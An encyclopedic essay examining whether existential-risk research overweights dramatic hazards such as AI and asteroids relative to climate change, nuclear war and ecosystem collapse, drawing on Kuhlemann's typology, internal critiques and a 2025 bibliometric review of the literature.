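# Does existential-risk research favour dramatic risks over climate change and war?

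## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could drive humanity to extinction or permanently ruin its prospects. The researchers include philosophers, computer scientists, biologists and climate scientists, many of them at a handful of institutes in Britain and the United States. They study hazards such as asteroid impacts, engineered viruses, climate change, nuclear war and superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. Critics, including some inside the institutes, say these researchers give too much attention to sudden, spectacular scenarios and too little to war and environmental damage.

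### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes outcomes that leave people alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a permanent world dictatorship.

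Bostrom distinguished endurable global risks from existential ones by whether humanity could eventually recover. He classed moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity and even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, though he added that an endurable risk may still be very serious. He also counted a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as endurable, but an all-out war between the United States and Russia might not be.

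Global catastrophic risk is a broad category that includes existential risk as its extreme. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković popularised the term in a 2008 book, using it for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) call this the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. Today the term more commonly means the risk that a significant fraction of all humans will die, or that well-being will fall significantly across the world.

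Which hazards deserve most attention depends on whether the subject is global catastrophic risk or existential risk. In a world of eight billion people, suppose one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody this century and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 80 million. Each has an expected toll of eight million deaths, so someone studying global catastrophic risk might weigh them equally. Someone studying existential risk would put nearly all the weight on the first, because human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

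Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk is needlessly strict, so that it excludes mass suffering on a planetary scale if humanity survives. Somebody who works only on existential risk in Bostrom's sense will spend little time on two degrees of warming, and the reason may be the definition rather than the preference for dramatic risks that critics allege. Whether the definition is a good one is an ethical question.

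### How the field grew

War and the environment were the field's first subjects. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins the modern story with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later put a "Doomsday Clock" on its cover to show how near they thought disaster was. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led in 1957 to the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War in contact and contributed to several arms-control treaties. Soon after the Second World War, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn linked soil erosion and pollution to the collapse of civilisation.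 Rachel Carson, in *Silent Spring* (1962), called chemical contamination, along with nuclear war, the central problem of her age.

A field that treated all such dangers as one class emerged only in the 2000s. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Several early researchers had ties to transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limitations, and many were particularly interested in advanced AI. Later the field drew people and money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy.

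Arms control and climate science already had their own journals, conferences and government funders when these institutes opened. The founders of the new field were choosing what to add to that work, and their choices look more or less skewed towards dramatic risks depending on whether one counts the existing work.

### The claim and the hazards it compares

The full claim is that the field gives too much weight to dramatic scenarios with technological or natural causes, and too little to military and environmental dangers. The lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2019) gave the two groups their best-known labels in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*. Researchers in the field have conceded part of the claim. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a special issue of *Futures*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that existing research typically focuses on separate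 "knock out" events. They list asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, physics experiments that go wrong and artificial superintelligence as examples, but not war or slow environmental decline.

The hazards fall into four groups:

- natural: asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, and pandemics that arise without human design;
- technological: superintelligence with harmful goals, engineered pathogens, accidents in high-energy physics, and "grey goo", a hypothetical disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere;
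- military: nuclear war above all, including nuclear winter (global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities), together with biological weapons and conventional war between great powers;
- environmental: climate change, the loss of species and ecosystems, and the exhaustion of natural resources.

*Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a recent survey of the subject, covers hazards from all four groups: natural cataclysms of the past, climate change and environmental degradation, nuclear weapons, and AI and engineered biology. The groups overlap. An engineered virus is a technological hazard if it escapes from a laboratory and a military one if a state releases it, and nuclear winter is an environmental disaster with a military cause.

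Nuclear war is a difficult case for the claim. It would be sudden and spectacular, and it depends on a technology that did not exist before 1945. If researchers were drawn to drama, nuclear war ought to be one of their favourite subjects. Where it gets less attention than superintelligence, something besides drama must be part of the reason. Researchers may prefer newer subjects, or they may think nuclear war is already well covered. In his own paper, Bostrom calls reducing the risk of nuclear war a well-recognised priority and says that he has nothing to add to the "vast literature" on it.

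A hazard can therefore be dramatic, neglected, both or neither. Nuclear war is dramatic, and many analysts have studied it since the 1940s. Very large volcanic eruptions are just as sudden, but Jehn and colleagues cite volcanologists who were still trying to raise the alarm about them in 2019. Ordinary climate change is gradual, and a large scientific community studies it. Stressed ecosystems might also fail together gradually, but the ecologists Kareiva and Carranza, whose paper Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce, stress how little anyone understands about how this could happen.

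### When uneven attention is a bias

Hazards differ in likelihood, in severity and in how much anyone can do about them, so good judgement would give some more research than others. An attention bias exists only where a risk gets more or less attention than its probability, severity and room for improvement warrant, and where something irrelevant causes the gap. The critics usually suspect vividness. The backgrounds of a field's founders could also cause a bias. A field started by technologists, for example, might lean towards technology even if nobody in it found the subject exciting.

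There are three reasonable yardsticks for deciding what a risk warrants, and they can give different answers about the same hazard.

The simplest test compares the attention a hazard gets with its expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. If superintelligence carried ten times the expected harm of nuclear war, ten times as many papers would be no sign of bias. Both inputs are hard to estimate, because nobody has observed the frequency of human extinction and severity depends on the choice between existential and global catastrophic risk. It can also be unclear which hazard caused the harm. Ecological damage might kill few people directly and still leave a society less able to survive a later shock. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to research on past mass extinctions which suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience before an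 asteroid or a volcano destroyed them. Attributing all the deaths to the final shock would undercount the harm done by the earlier, slower damage.

Risks can be compared by marginal value instead of size. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of effort would do. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a catastrophe given total effort *x* to prevent it, and let *S* be its severity. The value of an extra unit of effort is then the resulting fall in *p*(*x*) multiplied by *S*. A sensible planner would move people and money between hazards until this value was the same for all of them. Bostrom gives a version of this idea in his first pages, saying that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make it much more or less probable.

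This yardstick can justify very uneven attention inside a small field. Suppose that each doubling of the workforce on any hazard removes the same amount of expected harm. One extra researcher achieves about 95 times as much on a hazard that has ten researchers as on one that has a thousand. If the thousand work on nuclear war or climate change, newcomers do more good elsewhere, even when the crowded hazard is the bigger threat. This assumption about diminishing returns may fail, however, because some hazards may be so hard to influence that the first ten researchers achieve nothing.

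The value of *x* also depends on whose effort is counted. Jehn and colleagues stress that the literature using the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" is much smaller than the literature relevant to such risks, and most research on nuclear war is not linked to it through shared references. Counting only the field's own papers therefore makes nuclear war look more neglected than it is. The size of the outside literature doesn't settle the question either, because a thousand studies of deterrence may include very few on whether anyone would survive. Jehn and colleagues cite Scouras, who in 2019 called for urgent research into the consequences of a nuclear war because the estimates were so uncertain.

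One way to judge whether vividness distorts research is to compare the attention researchers now give a hazard with the attention they would think it deserved if they met the same facts without the striking images. Bostrom described this problem in 2002 as "good-story bias". He reasoned that if films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overrating scenarios that make a good plot, and on reflection should give more credence to dull hypotheses.

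The direction of the effect is less obvious than the critics suppose. Bostrom's example of a dull scenario was the sudden extinction of humanity without warning, which makes a poor film because the heroes have nothing to do. His correction would therefore lead people to take some abrupt catastrophes more seriously. The availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind, also suggests that people tend to underrate disasters without precedent, such as a hostile superintelligence, compared with the wars and floods they remember. Films depict environmental ruin too. Kareiva and Carranza complain that these films blame corporate greed and never ignorance of how ecosystems behave, so that audiences look for the danger in the wrong place.

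### Which evidence bears on which yardstick

Each kind of evidence supplies only part of what a yardstick needs.

| Kind of evidence | What it supplies | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Publication counts | Written attention to each hazard | Expected harm; marginal value, if the count includes work outside the field |
| Funding and staffing | Effort already in place | Marginal value; also the attention side of expected harm |
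| Probabilities from experts and forecasters | How likely each catastrophe is | Expected harm |
| Models of the hazards | Deaths and the chance of recovery | Expected harm; marginal value, if they show what a precaution would change |
| Psychological experiments | The effect of vividness on judgement | Vividness |
| Case histories | Whether attention rose and fell with the evidence | Vividness |
| Conceptual argument | Which outcomes count as harm, and what a list of hazards omits | All three |

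Publication counts are the most common evidence in the dispute, but they settle very little on their own. Even if a count shows that papers on AI outnumber papers on nuclear war, the critic still has to show that the ratio is wrong and that something irrelevant produced it. Experiments may establish that a vivid story raises people's estimates of a danger, but the participants are usually members of the public, and specialists who have worked on the danger for years may not respond in the same way.

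Probability estimates raise a subtler problem, because many of the people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe or a deadly engineered pandemic are the same people whose choice of subject is in dispute. If a vivid scenario has inflated both their interest and their estimates, attention will closely match expected harm, and comparing the two will not reveal the bias. Influence can also run the other way, since researchers who think a danger is probable have good reason to study it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires outside evidence, either estimates by forecasters who do not work on the hazard or cases in which the technical facts changed and it is possible to check whether attention changed with them.

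## The argument that research favours dramatic scenarios

Kuhlemann (2018) makes the most detailed version of the claim in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, published in the journal *Foresight*. She discusses the biases that affect how people think about global catastrophes, and asks whether existential risks are much more pressing than other catastrophic ones. She then divides risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" and argues that people neglect the unsexy ones for poor reasons.

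### Kuhlemann's two kinds of risk

In a guide to risk studies for effective altruists, Cooke explains that a "sexy" risk has three features. It is epistemically neat, meaning that it clearly belongs to one or a few established disciplines. Astronomers study asteroids, for example, and epidemiologists and doctors study pandemics. It strikes suddenly, within hours or at most a few years. It also involves advanced technology as the cause of the disaster, the only cure for it, or both. Kuhlemann thinks such stories appeal to people's high opinion of what human technology can do.

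An "unsexy" risk is epistemically messy. It crosses disciplines, and no institution deals with that sort of problem. It builds up gradually, often through hidden damage to shared goods. Human behaviour and attitudes drive it, so preventing it may take radical social change rather than an invention.

| Hazard | Discipline | Onset | Technology or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Astronomy | Sudden | Natural cause, with technology as the remedy |
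| Hostile AI | Computer science, neuroscience and philosophy | Sudden in the best-known scenarios | Technology as cause and proposed remedy |
| Climate change | Many natural and social sciences | Gradual, over decades | Energy use, farming and other behaviour |

Asteroid impact fits the "sexy" type well, although technology is involved only as the remedy. Hostile AI fits less well, because studying it takes three disciplines and human behaviour helps to drive it, since companies and governments choose to build the systems. Researchers also disagree about whether it would happen suddenly. In *Guest editorial*, which introduces the *Foresight* issue, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) describe a paper in which Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue against a very rapid takeover by machines.

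Climate change in its ordinary form has all the marks of an unsexy risk, but some climate scenarios are sudden and technological. One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return rapidly. The marks belong to particular scenarios rather than to whole hazards, so a researcher could study dramatic climate scenarios or slow AI ones.

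### Why people might neglect unsexy risks

The title of Kuhlemann's paper names three reasons why people neglect unsexy risks. Complexity makes these risks hard to study, explain and fund. Creeping normalcy, a phrase from the writer Jared Diamond, is the tendency to accept each small change as normal and lose sight of how much conditions have changed overall. Conceit is her term for a "hubris-laden failure of imagination", an overconfidence that limits which disasters people can take seriously.

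Complexity is the most plausible of these causes inside a university, where departments and grant panels tend to follow disciplinary lines. A young scientist might avoid a messy subject for career reasons, even without finding asteroids exciting. Creeping normalcy should affect climate scientists less, because they compare today's temperatures with nineteenth-century records, though it may matter more for ecosystems that nobody monitored. Conceit could work in either direction, since someone with great faith in technology might overrate superintelligence as a subject, or dismiss the danger because they are sure engineers will solve it.

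Another difficulty is that each mark of a sexy risk can be a relevant reason for studying it, and attention is biased only if its cause is irrelevant. Neat problems are often easier to make progress on. Sudden disasters leave no time to learn from the early damage, so work done beforehand is worth more. New technologies have no track record and few regulators. Kuhlemann could answer that slow damage is also easiest to prevent early, and that a society which waits for unmistakable harm will always act late. Deciding between these arguments requires facts about particular hazards.

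In 2018, Kuhlemann argued at the main conference of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that sexy risks get more resources and air time. Häggström and Rhodes grant that many scenarios in their special issue have a "sometimes science fiction-like character". To the extent that this drama distracts people from slower emergencies, they write, her paper is an effective antidote. Their issue also covered less dramatic risks, opening with a survey by Phil Torres that put environmental degradation among the three main sources of existential risk in the coming century.

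### The problem of overpopulation

Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation, not climate change. She considers overpopulation the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk, and tentatively describes it as a "pattern of risking", a phrase that stresses what people keep doing rather than any single event. According to Cooke, the vast majority of global catastrophic risk scholars do not take this example seriously.

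There are exceptions. Population Matters, which campaigns on overpopulation, reports that an Australian body of scientists and citizens listed it among ten catastrophic threats to human survival. Other researchers give population growth a smaller role, as something that makes societies easier to harm.

Scholars may generally reject the subject because they examined the evidence and found the danger small, which would be good judgement, or because it is awkward to discuss, which would be the kind of neglect that Kuhlemann describes. Their lack of interest fits both explanations, so it cannot count as evidence for hers until somebody has shown independently that the danger is large.

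The typology still works without the example of overpopulation, because none of its criteria depends on population. But her further claim, that unsexy risks may be far more urgent than sexy ones, needs another example that is both serious and neglected. Climate change is an awkward choice because so many scientists outside the field work on it. The world's dependence on a few species of staple crop might be better. That risk builds gradually and comes from human behaviour, and readers can see why a new crop disease could be dangerous without accepting a disputed view of population.

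### Looking only at hazards

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, use crop dependence as one of their own examples. Their complaint is less about which hazards researchers choose than about how they study them. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is what kills people, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it kill them, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake endangers a town only if the town lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail.

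Someone who studies only hazards could miss more effective ways to reduce risk. Suppose that five hazards contribute equally to total risk, and that all five would kill mainly by disrupting the supply of a few staple crops. Halving one hazard would remove a tenth of the total risk, while halving the dependence on those crops would remove half of it. Cooke warns against putting real numbers into such formulas, because the factors overlap. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards would overwhelm any society, however robust, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable.

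They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for constant food and light. People create others by omission, such as failing to build a defence against asteroids, or by negligence, such as running electricity grids so centralised that a solar flare could disable them. Governments keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. The United States holds nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, accepting some danger of accidental war in exchange for a stronger deterrent.

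Several of these examples involve asteroids and nuclear weapons, so researchers can study vulnerability without turning away from dramatic hazards, though they will ask different questions about them. On AI, Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on whether a superintelligence would share human values. Much weaker systems could also increase the danger. AI surveillance might help the police catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also strengthen a totalitarian government or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where a country hides its missiles.

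They also worry about merely "symbolic" safety. A government might fund vaccine production or technical research on AI, conclude that it had dealt with the danger, and leave weak institutions and ecosystems as they were. Humanity could then defeat a pandemic but succumb to ecological collapse a few decades later.

Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not think the field is "looking in the wrong places", and they regard work on hazards as necessary. They admit that their approach makes the subject more complicated and that its benefits may not outweigh its drawbacks. Their historical evidence also complicates Kuhlemann's contrast between gradual and sudden risks, because a slow cause can have a sudden effect. They cite Diamond's view that civilisations can decline slowly, but also the historian Niall Ferguson's view that a complex society may look stable for a long time and then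 fall abruptly after a small disturbance.

Researchers have taken up the idea to some degree. Cremer and Kemp found that the paper had 24 citations by May 2021, compared with 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers, which had been in print for much longer. By 2024 the editors of an anthology that reprinted the paper were calling its approach widely adopted. *What could go wrong?*, an overview of attempts to list possible crises, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations on hazards that could escalate when they meet matching vulnerabilities and exposures. Cooke still finds a heavy emphasis on hazards in current work.

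### Values inside the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised the field from within. They argue that it is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" built on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want to maximise the total amount of well-being, so they think adding a happy person makes the world better. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people should do whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

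According to Cremer and Kemp, these beliefs enter the research through the definition of existential risk. In later work Bostrom tied humanity's potential to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By this definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this.

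The beliefs also affect how much priority the category gets. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ (ten billion) expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. On this view, preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people but leave humanity able to recover matters less than reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million. Bostrom accordingly wrote that even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

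Researchers must then decide which hazards could cause extinction, and Cremer and Kemp think the usual method favours speculative ones. It requires a "kill mechanism", a way for the hazard to kill everyone. Extensive data on climate change limit the scenarios researchers can propose. There are fewer such limits for a machine nobody has built, so a complete scenario is easier to construct and harder to rule out. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They wrote in 2021, before much of the present evidence about advanced AI existed, so their argument applies mainly to how AI first became a priority.

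The arithmetic does not by itself favour AI. If a one-in-a-million chance of extinction matters enormously, it matters just as much when the cause is climate change. The huge number of possible future people may be a reason to rank extinction above other harms, but not to rank one cause of extinction above another. Researchers would introduce a bias if they used different standards of proof. For example, they might take AI seriously because nobody can rule out that it will cause extinction, and set climate change aside because nobody can prove that it will. Cremer and Kemp describe something close to this double standard, and a committed longtermist ought to object to it as strongly as they do.

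Nor does Bostrom's definition exclude slow hazards, since a permanent collapse would qualify whether the cause was a war or exhausted soil.

A defender of the field might add that unusual values do no harm in a small community. Governments, charities and most academics already serve living people, so a few hundred researchers who concentrate on the far future add something that others leave out. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct. They object that words such as "value" and "potential" hide a moral choice from the people it affects, while members of the field advise governments on everyone's behalf. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are best. They note that few people would dispute that extinction is bad, so researchers can study its causes without first agreeing on the ethics.

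The techno-utopian approach may also be less uniform than the label implies. Cremer and Kemp call it an "ideal type" that individual writers match only in part. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, distinguishes several successive "waves" with different definitions, values and methods.

### Technological fixes and ranked lists

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods see the same faith in technology in Bostrom's writing style. He presents risks in lists and typologies, which they compare to a high-level government briefing. Readers can see the dangers at a glance, but the format leaves little room for politics or for who suffers most. They think it encourages people to look to "heroic technocrats" for rescue. Schuster and Woods prefer the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that no permanent solution could protect people from one another and that their best hope lay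 in durable public institutions.

The objection is stronger for hazards that people create than for those such as asteroids, which no institution can stop without the technology to deflect them. Cremer and Kemp complain that leading texts treat dangerous technologies as more or less inevitable, and so recommend building safe technologies first instead of banning dangerous ones. They cite a 1976 convention against military weather modification as a counterexample. The convention seems to have curtailed research on the subject. Cooke observes that effective altruists have since begun to think of advanced AI as something people could slow down or even stop.

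Schuster and Woods also object to what they call the "rhetoric of probability". In 2002 Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters he called "bangs" from most to least probable, but gave no calculations. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and superintelligence. Natural pandemics, asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. Schuster and Woods argue that such a list sounds like risk assessment but mainly prompts speculation.

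Schuster and Woods are right that a ranking without numbers or reasons is weak evidence. But Bostrom ranks nuclear war above superintelligence and puts asteroids near the end, so his order does not simply follow how dramatic the risks are. Schuster and Woods also find it curious, after COVID-19, that pandemics rank so low. COVID-19 does not count against his ranking, which concerned the chance that a natural disease would wipe out humanity. Critics who say that climate change deserves more attention than superintelligence are also judging how likely and how severe each would be, even if they give no figures.

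Schuster and Woods's most distinctive argument concerns genocide. Their own database searches found thousands of papers on the subject. Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk because the rest of humanity survives, though that makes little difference to the members of a destroyed society. Schuster and Woods reply that those who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human permanently, which is close to Bostrom's own description of a lasting loss of potential. They also quote Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the loss of species.

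### Is extinction a good enough reason?

Existential-risk researchers can reply to most of these critics that the field exists to study extinction and similarly permanent losses, so it is right to pass over harms that are terrible but survivable. An oncologist is not biased for ignoring heart disease. They can add that other people already study genocide, poverty and ordinary climate damage.

This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the field to cover every large harm, but it does not answer Schuster and Woods, who are criticising the definition itself. Telling them that genocide falls outside it only repeats their complaint. To answer them, a defender has to argue that extinction is so much worse than other disasters that it deserves its own field. Many people would agree, including some who reject the techno-utopian approach.

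The reply also assumes that somebody knows which harms are survivable. In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) says there is significant disagreement over whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk, and argues that some earlier work understated the case for including it. Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands human societies or the Earth system well enough to draw a clean line between existential and lesser catastrophes. They would ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether it is an existential risk. By the field's own standard, a process that killed nobody directly but raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.1% would matter more than a hazard with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone outright.

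The definition therefore justifies neglecting climate change only if climate change has little effect, direct or indirect, on the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. That may be true, but researchers have to study the climate and society to find out.

### Telling a bias from a judgement

Kuhlemann and the other critics identify several possible sources of bias: disciplines that reward neat problems, methods that consider only hazards, and a standard of proof that is easier to meet with a good story. Their arguments are conceptual or rest on readings of prominent texts, and these sources may have had little effect in practice. The attention that AI receives cannot show whether the research is biased, because AI is both dramatic and, in the view of many researchers, among the most likely causes of extinction.

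Asteroids are a better test. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of no more than 0.05% per century for extinction from all natural hazards combined, and Häggström and Rhodes agree that human-made dangers are much larger over that period. A field that chose its subjects by their likelihood of causing extinction would therefore spend little on asteroids compared with engineered pathogens, while one that chose them for their drama would make asteroids a popular subject. Crop dependence tests the opposite case, an undramatic risk that may be important. If it proved to add substantially to the chance of a permanent collapse, and studying it were cheap and useful, the field's definition would not easily explain its continued neglect.

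## What counts of publications show

In July 2025, Jehn and colleagues published the first systematic count of the existential-risk literature. They found much work on climate change and relatively little on asteroids, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if researchers chose their subjects for drama. AI was the largest subject, while nuclear war and ecosystem collapse received far less attention.

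### How the reviewers sorted the literature

On 3 July 2024 the reviewers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. It returned 3,437 documents.

The reviewers then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same sources. A shared source counts for more when few other documents cite it. If 500 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 article, for example, that shared citation adds 1/500 to the strength of the link between any two of them. A study of potato disease that only two documents cite would add 1/2 to the link between them. Software gathered strongly linked documents into clusters, and the reviewers read titles and abstracts to work out what each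 cluster was about.

About half of the documents shared few or no references with the rest, so they fell outside the clusters. The reviewers searched these by hand for important work. They also removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents for the detailed review, in ten clusters: foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

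### The balance of subjects

The field's output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Around a quarter of each year's publications concern AI (roughly forty documents in 2023), and climate change is a close second. Nearly all the other clusters of publications also discuss AI.

The proportions have changed fairly little since 2010. The main exceptions are a steady decline in work on governance, a new cluster on food security that began in 2015, and a jump in papers on pandemics in 2020. Output in every other cluster fell or stayed the same that year, possibly because researchers had turned to COVID-19.

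Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues find this especially striking because the threat is so present and scholars have studied it for so long. Research on asteroids, comets and ecosystem collapse is largely missing. The reviewers also found no document that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

Researchers in the field may still write about a subject that has no cluster of its own. Papers on one hazard can end up in several clusters if their authors draw on different literatures. The food security cluster, for example, deals largely with catastrophes that block sunlight, including nuclear war, but its authors mostly cite nuclear war as a reason for studying something else. A few documents elsewhere in the collection treat nuclear war directly. In one from 2018, Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger argue that 100 nuclear weapons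 are enough for any country to deter an attack, and that smaller arsenals would make a nuclear winter less likely.

### Testing Kuhlemann's typology

If Kuhlemann is right, existential-risk researchers write a lot about sudden, technological hazards that belong to an established discipline, and little about gradual ones that arise from human behaviour. The review provides a way to check this prediction for each hazard. The last column of the table concerns a rival explanation, that these researchers leave older subjects to the people who already study them.

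| Hazard | Kuhlemann's type | Attention within the field | Does the typology fit? | Long-standing research community outside the field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Mostly sexy | About a quarter of publications | Yes | No |
| Ecosystem collapse | Unsexy | Largely missing | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Unsexy | Close behind AI | No | Yes |
| Asteroids and comets | Sexy | Largely missing | No | Yes |
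| Nuclear war | Mostly sexy | No cluster | No | Yes |

The typology fits AI and ecosystem collapse but not the other three. The verdict on nuclear war is the least certain of these, because research on the effects of a nuclear war spans physics, climate science, agronomy and political science.

Asteroids, which have no cluster of publications, are the clearest counterexample to the claim that the field favours dramatic risks. Jehn and colleagues think researchers pass over them because a large impact is unlikely soon and its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. Both are good reasons to spend little time on a hazard. Nanotechnology, which topped Bostrom's 2002 list of sudden disasters, has no cluster either.

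Even the match for AI is looser than the table suggests, because the AI cluster covers much more than a sudden machine takeover. Some of its documents argue that the danger is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons are more worrying. Others discuss the near-term effects of AI on society, or whether machines might deserve moral consideration. In 2024 Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued for more attention to "accumulative" AI risk, in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses. That is close to an unsexy risk by Kuhlemann's criteria, but any count by hazard would put it under AI.

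Pandemics, which Kuhlemann would class as "sexy", do have a cluster of papers. But much of it discusses COVID-19, and most of its authors use "existential risk" loosely, to mean something very bad. The size of the cluster is therefore weak evidence of which threats to humanity's survival researchers prefer to study.

The food security cluster is relevant to the world's dependence on a few staple crops. Its researchers study how to feed people after a catastrophe, for example with protein from microbes or food from leaves. Most of their work goes back to two papers from 2015, and a small group of authors wrote most of it. They mostly consider sudden hazards: volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, and solar storms that knock out electricity grids. Research on simultaneous harvest failures in the main grain-growing regions lies largely outside the field. The field therefore studies food supply, an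 undramatic subject, but chiefly as a response to dramatic hazards.

The history of this cluster also shows that a cluster's size can mislead. In a literature of 150 documents a year, a few productive people can create a new subject, and a subject may be missing simply because no such person has taken it up.

### Older subjects with their own researchers

Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field has little work on nuclear war and ecosystem collapse because large communities were studying them before anyone used the term "existential risk". Nuclear strategists and ecologists had little reason to adopt a new label. Catastrophe from AI became widely discussed only in the past two decades, when the new terms were available.

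This explanation fits four of the five hazards in the table, while the typology fits two. It fails for climate change, which scientists have studied for about as long as nuclear war. According to the reviewers, the climate cluster mainly represents people in the field thinking about climate change, so climate scientists who borrowed the field's terms can't account for most of it. Pandemics are another exception, since epidemiology is far older than existential-risk research.

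A score of four against two is weak evidence when there are so few hazards to compare. Both explanations could also be partly true. A new technology is likely both to lack an established research community and to make a good story, so the case of AI doesn't help to choose between them. Ecosystem collapse doesn't help either, because it is both undramatic and an old subject.

The reviewers point to the field's history to explain the prominence of AI. Bostrom mentioned AI only in passing in his 2002 paper, but much of the early work that used the new terms gave it major attention, and that attention has grown since. The reviewers do not judge whether the early emphasis was justified. They recommend more research on other subjects, but do not want less on AI.

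### What the search missed

The reviewers searched for two phrases, so they missed relevant work that did not use them. They give an example from their own group, a study of whether seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, which was left out because it never mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. The search also missed the main computer simulations of nuclear winter and its effect on harvests, and much of the economics of extreme climate change. The count therefore understates how much scholars know about war and the environment, though it may still fairly reflect what people in the field choose to write.

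Loose use of "existential risk" has the opposite effect. Only two documents in the climate cluster discuss what would count as an existential risk from climate change. One includes threats to the survival of an individual or a single community, and the other defines the danger by temperature, calling warming above 3°C catastrophic and above 5°C "beyond catastrophic". Under a strict definition of existential risk, climate change might not come so close to AI in the publication counts.

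The count probably understates the attention to AI as well. Researchers discuss much of the technical work on advanced AI on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not index. The reviewers cite a 2022 study by Jan Kirchner and others, who collected such research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared through ordinary academic channels. If unpublished work doubled the amount of writing on AI and left every other subject unchanged, AI's share would rise from 25% to 40%. The true figure might be lower, since people also post work on other hazards online, notably on the Effective Altruism Forum.

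Together, these errors probably make the field's lean towards AI look smaller than it is. The data end in July 2024, so they cannot show how later advances in AI have changed the balance.

### Hazards on lists and in United Nations documents

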